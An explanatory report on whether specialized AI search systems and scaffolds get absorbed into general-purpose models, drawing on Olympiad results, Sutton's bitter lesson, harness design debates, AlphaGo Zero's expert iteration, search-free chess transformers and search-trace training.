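# Absorption of specialized AI search systems into general-purpose models

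## What is claimed, and what would count as absorption

AI developers often pass a difficult milestone first with a system built for one domain and only later with a general-purpose model. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's mathematics programs AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal standard, after people had translated the problems into formal language by hand (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). A year later, Luong and Lockhart reported that a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, had scored 35 points, enough for gold, working from the problems in ordinary language (*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025).

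Some of the people who build specialized search systems think these systems are generally temporary. In their view, developers train what a system found, or the method it used, into the next general model, which then no longer needs the specialized parts. This report calls that process absorption. If they are right, the milestones of specialized and general systems belong to one line of work, and someone who cites both as signs of rapid progress counts part of that work twice.

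### Models, scaffolds and training

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete. The network's computation depends on its weights, numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Before answering, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, an intermediate text in which it can try, check and abandon approaches. A longer chain of thought uses more test-time compute, which is the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model.

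A scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model. It determines what the model reads, how many attempts it makes, which tools it can use and which answer to keep. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) defines the term slightly more narrowly, as a program that calls an unchanged model repeatedly, keeps a record between calls and chooses later queries based on earlier answers.

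Suppose a programming problem comes with a few examples of input and correct output. A simple scaffold samples 100 programs from the model, with enough randomness that they differ, runs each on the examples, discards those that fail and submits one that passes. If each attempt had a 2% chance of being right, and the attempts were independent, the probability that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Attempts by one model tend to share mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller, and the scaffold benefits only if the examples separate right programs from wrong ones. The blogger loafengr argues in *Prompting, Scaffolding, Post-Training* that once a system samples many answers, the quality of the selector matters as much as the quality of the generator.

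This is the simplest form of search, which generates many candidates and uses a test to choose among them. Other searches apply the test to unfinished work. In Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method, the model proposes several possible next steps and rates them, and the scaffold extends the promising ones and backtracks from the rest. The blogger amazaspshumik reports in *Agents* that this scaffold helped OpenAI's GPT-4 with the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With no further training, GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles when it wrote out a single line of reasoning and 74% inside the scaffold. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads AI for science at Google DeepMind, similarly describes a harness as an evaluation function and a search protocol attached to a language model in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific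 Revolution*.

Training can move some of this gain into the weights. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) credits the classical version to a 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues. In that version, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities after they have been softened, so that it also learns from the teacher's second and third choices. The teacher can also be a model plus its scaffold. In the programming example, the developer would collect the programs that passed the tests and train the model to write such programs on the first attempt.

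There is a difficulty with learning only from a teacher's text: the student never sees the situations into which its own mistakes will lead it. On-policy distillation therefore has the student write the text while the teacher scores each token. *EDGE* (2026) uses a variant in which teacher and student are the same model, except that the teacher also reads records of earlier experience that the deployed agent will not have. Training lowers the quantity

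D(student ‖ teacher) = average of [log p(student) − log p(teacher)],

where the average runs over what the student itself produces and p is the probability that each assigns to it. The quantity is zero when the two agree and large when the student favours actions that the better-informed teacher thinks unlikely. The method applies this pressure only where the extra information measurably improved the result. After training, the agent runs without the scaffold.

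In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model learns without a teacher by attempting a problem many times. An automatic check, such as a unit test, a known answer or a proof checker, scores each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The tests that let a scaffold pick one program out of 100 can therefore also serve as the reward. This is one reason to expect that training can often teach a model to produce what a scaffold can find by search. It is also why that expectation is weaker where there is no reliable check that is easy to run.

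### The claim, step by step

A specialist is a system whose training or scaffold was built for one domain. A generalist is one model offered for many domains and run without a scaffold built for the specific task. With these terms, the claim divides into four statements.

1. Specialists reach a given level of performance first.
2. Generalists reach that level soon afterwards.
3. They do so because developers trained the specialists' outputs or techniques into them.
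4. The record of specialists and the record of generalists are therefore not independent evidence about the pace of AI.

Dates and scores can show which system came first and how quickly the other followed, but not why it followed. General models have improved at nearly everything as developers gave them more data and computation, so a general model might have reached the same level by the same date even if the specialized system had never existed.

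Developers do assert the causal part. Logan Kilpatrick, who runs Google AI Studio, says in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, that scaffolding tends to run a couple of steps ahead of what is in the model, and that then "the model eats that scaffolding". He expects models to absorb much of what companies now build as agent harnesses within about 12 months. This is a forecast, and his company, which runs several of its products on its own harness, would benefit if customers stopped building theirs. He also grants that outside scaffolding keeps some value, for instance where a customer prefers a different search provider. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, speaks more directly of inheritance. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), he writes that the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques the laboratory pioneered with its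 game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He is in a position to know, but he does not say which techniques, or how much worse Gemini would be without them.

Inferring dependence from inheritance requires care, because two records can depend on each other without any absorption. Many specialized systems contain a general model. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, gets its candidate programs from Gemini models, and Kohli told Sequoia Capital that its search becomes more effective as Gemini gets better at code. A better general model then improves both records, but the influence runs from the general model to the specialist, the opposite of the direction claimed. Shared staff, chips and research budgets could have a similar effect. The later milestone is still evidence even if the ability was inherited, because it shows that one model can hold that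 ability alongside everything else it does. Dependence is a matter of degree, and how much to discount for it depends partly on the reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate a base rate.

### Absorption and replacement

The clearest form is absorption of outputs, in which the developer trains the generalist on data the specialist produced. A list of training sources would show the transfer. A small early example involves ReAct, a 2022 scaffold that makes a model alternate between reasoning, acting and reading the result. As amazaspshumik recounts, its inventors took 3,000 trajectories in which the scaffold, running on a very large model, had reached correct answers. They then trained smaller models to write out the whole trajectory, including thoughts, actions and observations. Results improved significantly on questions that need several steps of lookup.

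In absorption of technique, developers build a general-purpose model using a specialized system's method but not its data. STaR, also from 2022, has a model write out reasoning for many problems, keeps the reasoning that ends in a correct answer, trains the model on it and repeats. Training then includes the generate-and-filter routine that a scaffold would run while answering a question. Hassabis's remark about AlphaGo and Gemini is a claim of this sort. Such claims are easy to make too loosely, since any modern system draws on earlier ones. For a claim to count, the developer ought at least to name the method and say that the general-purpose model's training or reasoning used it.

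A case counts as replacement when a generalist matches or passes a specialist and nobody has shown that it used anything from the specialist. This classification is provisional, because developers keep most details of their training data private and a transfer could have gone undocumented. Similar behavior is not enough to show that a generalist inherited something from a specialist. Early scaffolds made models reflect on their work and try again. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero to reason by reinforcement learning, without a prior round of worked examples. Its developers reported that long chains of thought and moments of re-checking emerged during training, apparently because they helped to earn the reward. Someone who saw only the finished model might well have guessed that it had been trained on a scaffold's logs.

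Some specialized systems remain separate. Hassabis told Semafor, in an interview after his Nobel Prize, that the biology work still consisted of more specialized systems. He expects a future general model to call AlphaFold, the laboratory's structure predictor, as a tool when it needs a protein's structure. Calling a tool lets a general model deliver more, but the ability stays in the tool.

### Where the search ends up

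The phrase "built into the model" covers three different arrangements, which the scaffold with 100 programs can illustrate. In the first, training on the surviving programs makes the model more likely to write a correct program at the first attempt, so it answers without a search and the user pays for one attempt. In the second, the model drafts a program in its chain of thought, traces it step by step on the example, finds the error and rewrites it. The search still takes place each time, but in text and under the model's direction. In the third, the developer runs the old loop on its own servers and returns only the winning program. A customer who sees only the question and the answer may be unable to tell which arrangement was used.

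In *Demis Hassabis*, an interview by the startup investor Y Combinator, Hassabis describes the thinking modes of current models, meaning their chain of thought, as aspects of AlphaGo's approach coming back. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that generated text can replace a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* reports that, on modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), training a model to write a longer chain of thought let it match, and eventually exceed, a model with a shorter chain and a verifier guiding its search. The paper also shows that a model that can carry out every step of a harness may still be unable to represent the computation that the steps perform together. Modular arithmetic is a small, clean task, so the result does not show how far a large model could internalize the search behind a hard proof.

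Kilpatrick's remark, by contrast, is mostly about the product. He told Sequoia Capital that "the model" meant a set of weights two years earlier, but now covers a growing system around the weights, with search, code execution and an agent harness. In this sense, a model can "eat" a scaffold without any change to its weights. A model with a built-in loop is still a generalist if the loop serves every kind of request, but not if the developer tuned the loop for a single contest. Deep Think, the Gemini mode that won gold, explores several solutions in parallel and combines them, but Luong and Lockhart do not say whether the weights or a surrounding program directs this.

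Part of a scaffold cannot move into the weights. As loafengr points out, a network cannot itself search the web or run a Python script. It can learn when to take these actions, what to request and when to stop, but something outside it must carry them out. For example, amazaspshumik notes that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run inside substantial harnesses, which now supply files, tools and working notes more than they prescribe the order of the model's reasoning. A scaffold can also transfer ability between models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, a strong model writes a reusable harness for a weaker one without changing the weaker model's weights. This is not absorption, because the weaker model keeps the added ability only while it has the harness.

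### Questions for each case

A specialized system's result may depend on its network, its search, its checker or a strategy that people wrote by hand. It helps to consider these parts separately, because a general-purpose model could absorb some and not others. For example, it may be trained on the specialized system's training data but not use its search.

Whether a general-purpose model has absorbed a specialized system depends on which of the specialist's components it works without. Press accounts tend to present the later system as a plain model, but few of these systems are. The gold-medal Gemini, for example, had extra training on theorem-proving data, and its instructions included some general hints on Olympiad problems. If a general-purpose model still has the specialist's decisive component in another form, it has not learned to do without that component.

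Another question is what the developers document as passed from the specialist to the generalist. A technical report that names the data in a training run is strong evidence. An executive's recollection is weaker, particularly if given to mark an anniversary, and similar behaviour in the two systems is weaker still. The best evidence would be an ablation, in which researchers train the same generalist with and without the specialist's contribution and compare the two, but developers seldom publish one at full scale.

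The length of the lag depends on which dates are used. Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 but published its methodology in November 2025, after the general model's gold medal, so another team at the company could have used the methodology much earlier than a rival laboratory could. Measuring the lag also requires comparing the systems at the same level of performance. Each Olympiad sets different problems, so 35 points on one paper is only roughly comparable with 28 on another.

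Whether a general model has matched a specialized system depends partly on how much computation each used. Kohli told Sequoia Capital that the first answer from the AI co-scientist, a system of several Gemini models that criticize and rank one another's hypotheses, might differ little from what Gemini gives alone, and that the advantage appears as the computation continues, in some cases for days. Whether Gemini has "caught up" with such a system therefore depends on how long the system runs before the two are compared. Elapsed time is an imperfect measure of computation, because a system that explores many solutions in parallel can finish early and still use more. The 2024 Olympiad programs took up to three days on some problems and Gemini stayed within the contest's 4.5-hour limit, but Google DeepMind's two announcements do not give the number of chips used in either year.

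## What the bitter lesson implies about specialized search

People who expect specialized systems to be temporary often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation have far outperformed methods built on researchers' knowledge of a domain. He attributes this to computation getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed, so adding knowledge is one of the few ways they can improve a system. But over a slightly longer period than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and systems full of human knowledge are often poorly suited to using it.

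Sutton gives four examples. The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In Go, researchers had used knowledge of the game to avoid searching, but programs succeeded only 20 years after chess, with large-scale search and a value function (an estimate of who is winning) learned through self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat entries that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later relied on such knowledge even less. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features people had chosen.

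In each case, according to Sutton, researchers built their own knowledge into their systems, which helped at first. Then the gains levelled off, the built-in knowledge began to hinder progress, and the breakthrough came from an opposing approach that scaled up computation. He names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

### From the lesson to absorption

An argument from Sutton's essay to the absorption of specialized search systems needs five premises:

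1. Computation will keep getting cheaper.
2. As it does, general methods will overtake methods that depend on hand-built knowledge of a domain.
3. Specialized search systems owe their lead to hand-built knowledge.
4. General-purpose models are the general method that will overtake them.
5. They will do so because developers train the specialists' outputs or techniques into them.

Without the last premise, the argument implies only that specialized systems will be replaced, not that general-purpose models will inherit anything from them. Nothing in the essay supports that premise, and Sutton's examples, if anything, count against it. He writes that the early efforts in Go proved "irrelevant, or worse", and that vision researchers have discarded their older methods.

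The winning systems in Sutton's examples used general methods, but they were specialized too. The 1997 chess program played only chess, with special hardware and software, and the speech recognizers only transcribed speech. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar point about MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learned Atari games. Its training framework was general, but each network it produced played a single game. When Dwarkesh Patel raised this in his September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton replied that the developers had not been trying to build one agent for all the games. The bitter lesson could therefore hold in full even if every domain kept its own system.

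The case for inheritance has to rest on something else, most plausibly cost. A specialist's developer has already paid for the search, and the solutions it found can be used as training data. Sutton told Patel that one digital system could learn something once and later systems could start from a copy, which he called a huge saving. But he was sceptical when Patel suggested that future AI researchers might add hand-made improvements to a general learner. He said AlphaZero had improved on AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge and learning from experience, and he questioned the need to bring in other agents' expertise. He is also unsure whether a copy that had learned something very new could be merged back into the original, and worries that the imported knowledge might corrupt it.

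### Search and hand-built knowledge in one system

A specialized search system combines search, one of the two general methods Sutton favors, with the kind of built-in human knowledge he expects to fall behind. The scaffold discussed earlier samples 100 programs and submits one that passes the examples. If each attempt at a hard problem has a 0.02% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts will include a correct program about 2% of the time, and 10,000 attempts about 86% of the time. That improvement requires more computation but no new knowledge about programming.

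Suppose the developers add a list of algorithms that often solve contest problems and a rule that discards any program over a certain length. Both might help a weak model, but a stronger one would already know the algorithms, and the rule might discard its best answers. The bitter lesson implies that additions like these will stop being useful as models improve.

The test that picks the winning program is harder to classify. The examples that come with a problem help define a correct answer, and a system needs some such definition no matter how well it reasons. Sutton made a similar point to Patel, saying that without a goal there is no right or wrong, better or worse. But a test that developers write from their own sense of good work is closer to hand-built knowledge.

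If search scales, the lesson gives no reason to expect it to be absorbed into a model's weights. The essay is equally consistent with a model that answers at once, a model that explores for an hour in its chain of thought, and a product that runs thousands of attempts on the developer's servers. Sutton also writes that he wants agents that can discover as people can, rather than agents that contain what people have discovered. That favours absorbing a specialized system's method over absorbing its solutions. However, he was objecting to building in human discoveries, and a search system can produce more discoveries of its own as computation grows.

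### Objections

Sutton does not say how long "the long run" is. He puts 20 years between chess and Go and says the change in language processing took decades, so his examples give little reason to expect a general-purpose model to catch up with a specialized system within a year. To derive a lag from the lesson, a forecaster would need to know how much computation makes up for a given piece of hand-built knowledge, and how soon that much will be affordable. Sutton estimates neither. He also told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about one 70-year period and need not apply to the next. Sutton was arguably advising researchers where to put their effort, which requires only the direction of change. Forecasters also need dates, which have to come from particular cases.

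Shimon Whiteson, a computer scientist at Oxford, objected that the methods that scale are themselves human inventions. For example, Sutton acknowledges in the essay that modern vision networks kept convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image. People chose it because they knew that neighbouring pixels are related and that a useful feature can appear anywhere. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argued that every solution so far has needed substantial human ingenuity, so a fair comparison has to count everything each approach requires, including human work.

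Convolution has since lost some ground. As the blogger Lydia Nottingham recounts, the Vision Transformer of 2020 replaced it with a network that cuts the image into patches and makes far fewer assumptions about how they relate. But people invented the transformer too. Peike Li suggests a reading that leaves room for both sides, in which people keep applying their knowledge at higher levels while automation takes over the lower ones. Whiteson's objection supports the case for absorption, because if some human inventions survive the growth of computation, a technique first developed for a specialized system could be among them.

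The lesson may also depend on having a clear objective. In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), the blogger Drew Breunig points out that all of Sutton's fields have one. A game has a winner, a transcript can be compared with the words spoken, and people can label most images. He says most organizations he has encountered struggle to define their objectives. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning at OpenAI, rejects the related claim that reasoning models succeed only where answers are easy to verify. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a Latent Space podcast interview from June 2025, he cites Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes research reports. No simple measure identifies the best report, yet he says the models do extremely well and the product is very popular. Popularity is weak evidence of quality, and he is describing his employer's product. Either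 way, Breunig's objection is weaker in mathematics, programming and board games, where software can check results, than in office work.

Sutton doubts that large language models are an instance of his lesson. He told Patel that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, today's general-purpose models will be overtaken too, and their success against specialized systems is weak evidence of which approach will work best in the long run.

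*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, by Anna Rogers (ICLR Blogposts), identifies a loophole in the wording of Sutton's essay, which covers knowledge that researchers build into their systems but not knowledge in the training data. A game-playing program can generate new games using only computation, but people have to write the text that a language model learns from. Rogers does not think synthetic text removes this dependence, since the model that generates it also learned from people.

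Patel answers that a model trained on human text could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge has always been possible but has always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers get locked into their first approach. Patel held to his view a week later in a follow-up episode, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), arguing that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. StationLM, a site with notes on podcasts, quotes his comparison of human data with fossil fuels, which are not renewable but did not lead civilization down a dead end. Neither man offers an experiment that would settle the matter. Sutton makes an exception for mathematics, which he considers closer to planning than to learning about the physical world, and grants that a model can have the goal of finding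 a proof.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build reinforcement-learning environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this work will be pointless if models soon learn on the job. A developer who uses a purpose-built environment to teach a general-purpose model the skill of a specialized search system is still adding domain knowledge, but during training. The bitter lesson would therefore count against the absorbed skill as well as the specialized system.

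### What builders of agents expect

Brown applies the lesson to scaffolds. He told Latent Space that "the ideal harness is no harness" and that scale will eventually make much of what people are building unnecessary. When playing Pokémon became an informal test of models, he wanted OpenAI's o3 to play with no harness, even though it would not get very far. His main evidence is that developers had put a lot of work into systems that called GPT-4o, an earlier model, many times to get something like reasoning out of it. OpenAI then trained models that reasoned when given the bare question, and in many ways the scaffolds made their results worse. He expects the scaffolds that people now build around reasoning models to become obsolete too, and advises developers not to spend six months on one.

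Brown describes reasoning models as replacing the scaffolds, and he does not say that OpenAI trained those models on anything the scaffolds had produced. He would still allow some outside aids, such as a tool that a game-playing model could call to check whether a move is legal before making it.

An engineer at Anthropic has described how a harness for building whole applications shrank as the company's Claude models improved. The engineer writes that every component encodes an assumption about what the model cannot do. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early when it seemed to be running out of room in its context (the text it can read at one time), so the harness periodically cleared the context and started a fresh agent. This behavior was largely gone in Opus 4.5, so the engineer removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into sprints, in which the model built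 one feature at a time.

The planner and the evaluator stayed in the harness. Without a planner, the model built less ambitious applications. A separate evaluator still caught problems in work at the edge of the model's ability, but it had become unnecessary overhead on easier tasks. These are one engineer's judgements. An earlier attempt to cut back the harness all at once had failed to match the original's performance.

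Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes another function that moved into the model. When Claude writes code that calls its tools, it chooses how to combine them and which results to read. Letting Opus 4.6 filter its own tool outputs raised its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, from 45.3% to 61.6%.

The case for lasting harnesses comes largely from people who build them. Vivek Trivedy makes it in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), written for LangChain, a company that sells tools for building harnesses. He agrees that models will take over some planning and self-checking. In his account, models absorb a useful function after developers discover it, add it to the harness and train the next generation of models with that harness in the loop. He says one sign of this is that a model can get worse when someone changes the logic of a tool it trained with. But he maintains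 that a well-configured environment, the right tools, stored state and verification help any model "regardless of its base intelligence".

Some functions have even less to do with ability. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) lists several things an agent needs when it acts on real systems, including limited credentials, approval for actions that change something, an audit log and a kill switch. These restrict what the agent may do, and a more capable agent still needs them.

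Latent Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) points out that both camps have something to sell. They also disagree less than their slogans suggest, because Brown is mainly talking about scaffolds that supply reasoning, while much of what Trivedy defends is storage, tools and a place to run code. A specialized search system has both kinds of parts. Brown's prediction applies to its hand-written strategy, but a proof checker or test suite that runs outside the model is the sort of component Trivedy expects to last.

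## Board games: training a network to imitate its own search

Board games offer an unusually direct way to measure how much of a search a network can learn. The rules determine the result of every game, and the same network can play with search switched on or off. Each version can be given an Elo rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

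The main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first trained on games between people, but AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only by playing against itself (DeepMind, 2017). It used expert iteration, a loop in which search improves on a network's choices and the network then trains to imitate the search.

### One turn of the loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

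These first guesses guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible move sequences. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the network has not evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program includes the estimate in the running average for every move on the path. In training, the program ran 1,600 simulations before each move, taking about 0.4 seconds in total.

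At each position on the way down, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N).

Here, Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network first gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Total visits is the sum of N over all the moves in that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. A move can score well because it has led to good positions, or because the network gave it a high probability and the search has hardly tried it. The second part of the score shrinks as the search tries the move more often, so if a probable move keeps turning out badly, the search tries others instead.

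When the search ends, the visit counts become a new set of move probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks moves in proportion to their visits, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. The rules eventually determine the result z, which is +1 for positions in which the player to move went on to win and −1 for the others. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

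loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²,

where v is the network's estimate of the result and p(a) is its probability for move a. The first term penalizes wrong forecasts of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's, and the third, scaled by a small constant k, discourages large weights.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For simplicity, suppose also that A always returns a value of 0.1, B 0.5 and C −0.3. (In a real search, the values change as the tree gets deeper.) With c set to 1, the first two simulations go to A. For the third, A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × √2 / 3, or 0.38, while B, still untried, scores 0.3 × √2, or 0.42. The search therefore tries B, gets a higher value than it got from A, and chooses B again for the next five simulations. The ninth simulation goes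 to A and the tenth to B.

A now has three visits, B has seven and C has none, so π is 0.3, 0.7 and 0. B received the most visits, although the network gave A the highest probability. The second term of the loss is −(0.3 × log 0.6 + 0.7 × log 0.3), or about 1.00. The network computes its probabilities from a raw score for each move, and the slope of the loss with respect to each score is p − π, which is 0.3 for A, −0.4 for B and 0.1 for C. If a training step shifts each score by half that amount in the opposite direction, the probabilities become about 0.53, 0.37 and 0.10, and the term falls to 0.88. The next search from this position would visit B on its second simulation instead of its third. Because all positions share the same weights, the step also changes the network's probabilities in positions it has not been trained on.

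A newly trained network replaced the best one so far in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

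AlphaGo Zero was given no human strategy, but it was given the exact rules of Go. With these rules, it could compute exactly which position each move would produce during a search and determine who had won at the end of a game. Few problems outside games and mathematics can be simulated and scored without error.

### A student that improves its teacher

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed the method independently and formulated it in general terms. They call the network the apprentice and the search the expert. The apprentice plays games to generate positions, and the expert searches each position for a better move. A new apprentice trains on the expert's choices and then guides the expert. In principle, the method works with any search that improves on the network and any learner that can generalize from the results.

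They tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In one experiment, they trained one apprentice network to imitate the expert's chosen move and another to imitate the expert's visit counts for all the moves. The two networks predicted the expert's move about equally often, but the one trained on visit counts was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit counts show when two moves are nearly equally good, so training on them penalizes the network less for confusing the two.

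In another experiment, a network learned to play about as well as the plain tree search it was trained to imitate. The search ran 10,000 simulations per move, finished each one with random moves and used no network. After training on about 400,000 of the search's decisions, the network won 87 of 162 games against it without doing any search itself. When Anthony and colleagues added the network to the search, the combination won 97% of games against the plain search. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search had produced a win rate of only 56%.

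So a network can absorb a particular search completely, but this makes possible a stronger search that it has not yet absorbed. The network can learn from a search only if the search is better than the network. Anthony and colleagues say the speed of the loop depends on how much better the search is and how much of that gap the network can close in each round.

In AlphaGo Zero, search still gave a large lead over the network alone. Silver and colleagues trained a second version, with a larger network, for 40 days and rated it with and without search. Without search, the network played the move to which it assigned the highest probability and reached a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185.

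A difference of 2,130 points means the network would have practically no chance of beating the full program. Part of the difference arises because the full program had five seconds per move in the test, compared with about 0.4 seconds for the searches in training, so the network was measured against a stronger search than the one it had learned to imitate.

### Trading training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much extra training it takes to replace search. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using the method of AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's approach to other games. Jones then selected networks at various stages of training on the 9×9 board and varied the size of their searches from 1 to 512 positions per move.

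For each tenfold increase in training computation, a player could cut its search computation by a factor of about 15 and play equally well. This held down to a search of one position, where the network's move probabilities decide the move. At this rate, replacing a search of 225 positions with the network alone would take 100 times as much training. That may still be worthwhile, because training is done once, while search is repeated at every move. Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could so readily replace the other. Jones's suggested explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across every position that might arise.

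The trade-off does not show that a network of fixed size can absorb an unlimited amount of search. Jones varied the networks' size as well as the length of training, and each training run eventually levelled off. Hex on a 9×9 board is also small enough for the best players to reach perfect play, which more search cannot improve. Perfect play is out of reach in Go and chess. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) mentions that Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but it cites only Jones for the trade-off between training and search.

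### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network on the search results of a separate program, without using the network to improve that program. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days.

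They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. The program runs the network on each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also found the entire solution to 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorization cannot explain this result. But against other programs the network's rating was 2,299, compared with 2,713 for Stockfish at the time limit used to generate the training data. Ruoss and colleagues did not rate Stockfish against people, so the network's rating against programs is the one to use when judging how much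 it learned from Stockfish.

They also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a program built on AlphaZero's method. The tournament ratings are on a different scale from Lichess ratings.

| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | No | 2,259 | 94.5% |
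| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network alone | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Without search, Leela's network came within 52 points of AlphaZero with search. Search added 440 points to Leela, nearly as much as the 478 it added to AlphaZero. The networks differ in design and training, so this is not a controlled comparison. But it matches the pattern in Hex and Go, where a later network without search approaches the strength of an earlier system with search, but is still much weaker than the same network with search.

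Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a perfect copy of Stockfish's search is still out of reach and that closing the gap may take a new design or better training rather than a larger network. Their results show diminishing returns from size. Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, while roughly doubling it to 270 million added only 40, which left the largest network 412 points behind Stockfish. However, three sizes are few to extrapolate from, and 270 million parameters is small by the standards of language models.

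Some of the network's weaknesses come from what the training data leaves out. The network's input includes the current position but not the moves that led to it, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a workaround. The data also leaves out the winning sequences that Stockfish's search finds, recording only its evaluations. Every forced checkmate is labelled as a 100% chance of winning, no matter how many moves it would take. These labels don't train the network to prefer a mate in two to a mate in ten, so it may keep choosing moves that bring checkmate no closer.

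### Search written out as text

A language model can also learn from a record of the search itself, including failed branches. It can then search in its own chain of thought, whereas the chess transformer does no explicit search.

In 2024, Lehnert and colleagues at Meta built Searchformer, a transformer trained on records of A*, a classical algorithm for finding the shortest route to a goal. The records show when A* adds each state to its plans and when it finishes with it. The researchers then used a form of expert iteration, sampling many searches from the model and training it on shorter ones that still led to the best solution. The resulting model found a solution with the fewest possible moves for 93.7% of unseen puzzles in Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes into place. It used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the version of A* it had first learned from, though the puzzles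 were small and had exact rules.

Stream of Search, published the same year by Gandhi and colleagues, tested whether the failed branches of a search are useful for training. The task was Countdown, in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model trained on the complete records of simple solvers, including their mistakes and backtracking, was about 25 percentage points more accurate than one trained only on the best solutions. After further training on its own attempts, the first model solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the original solvers had solved.

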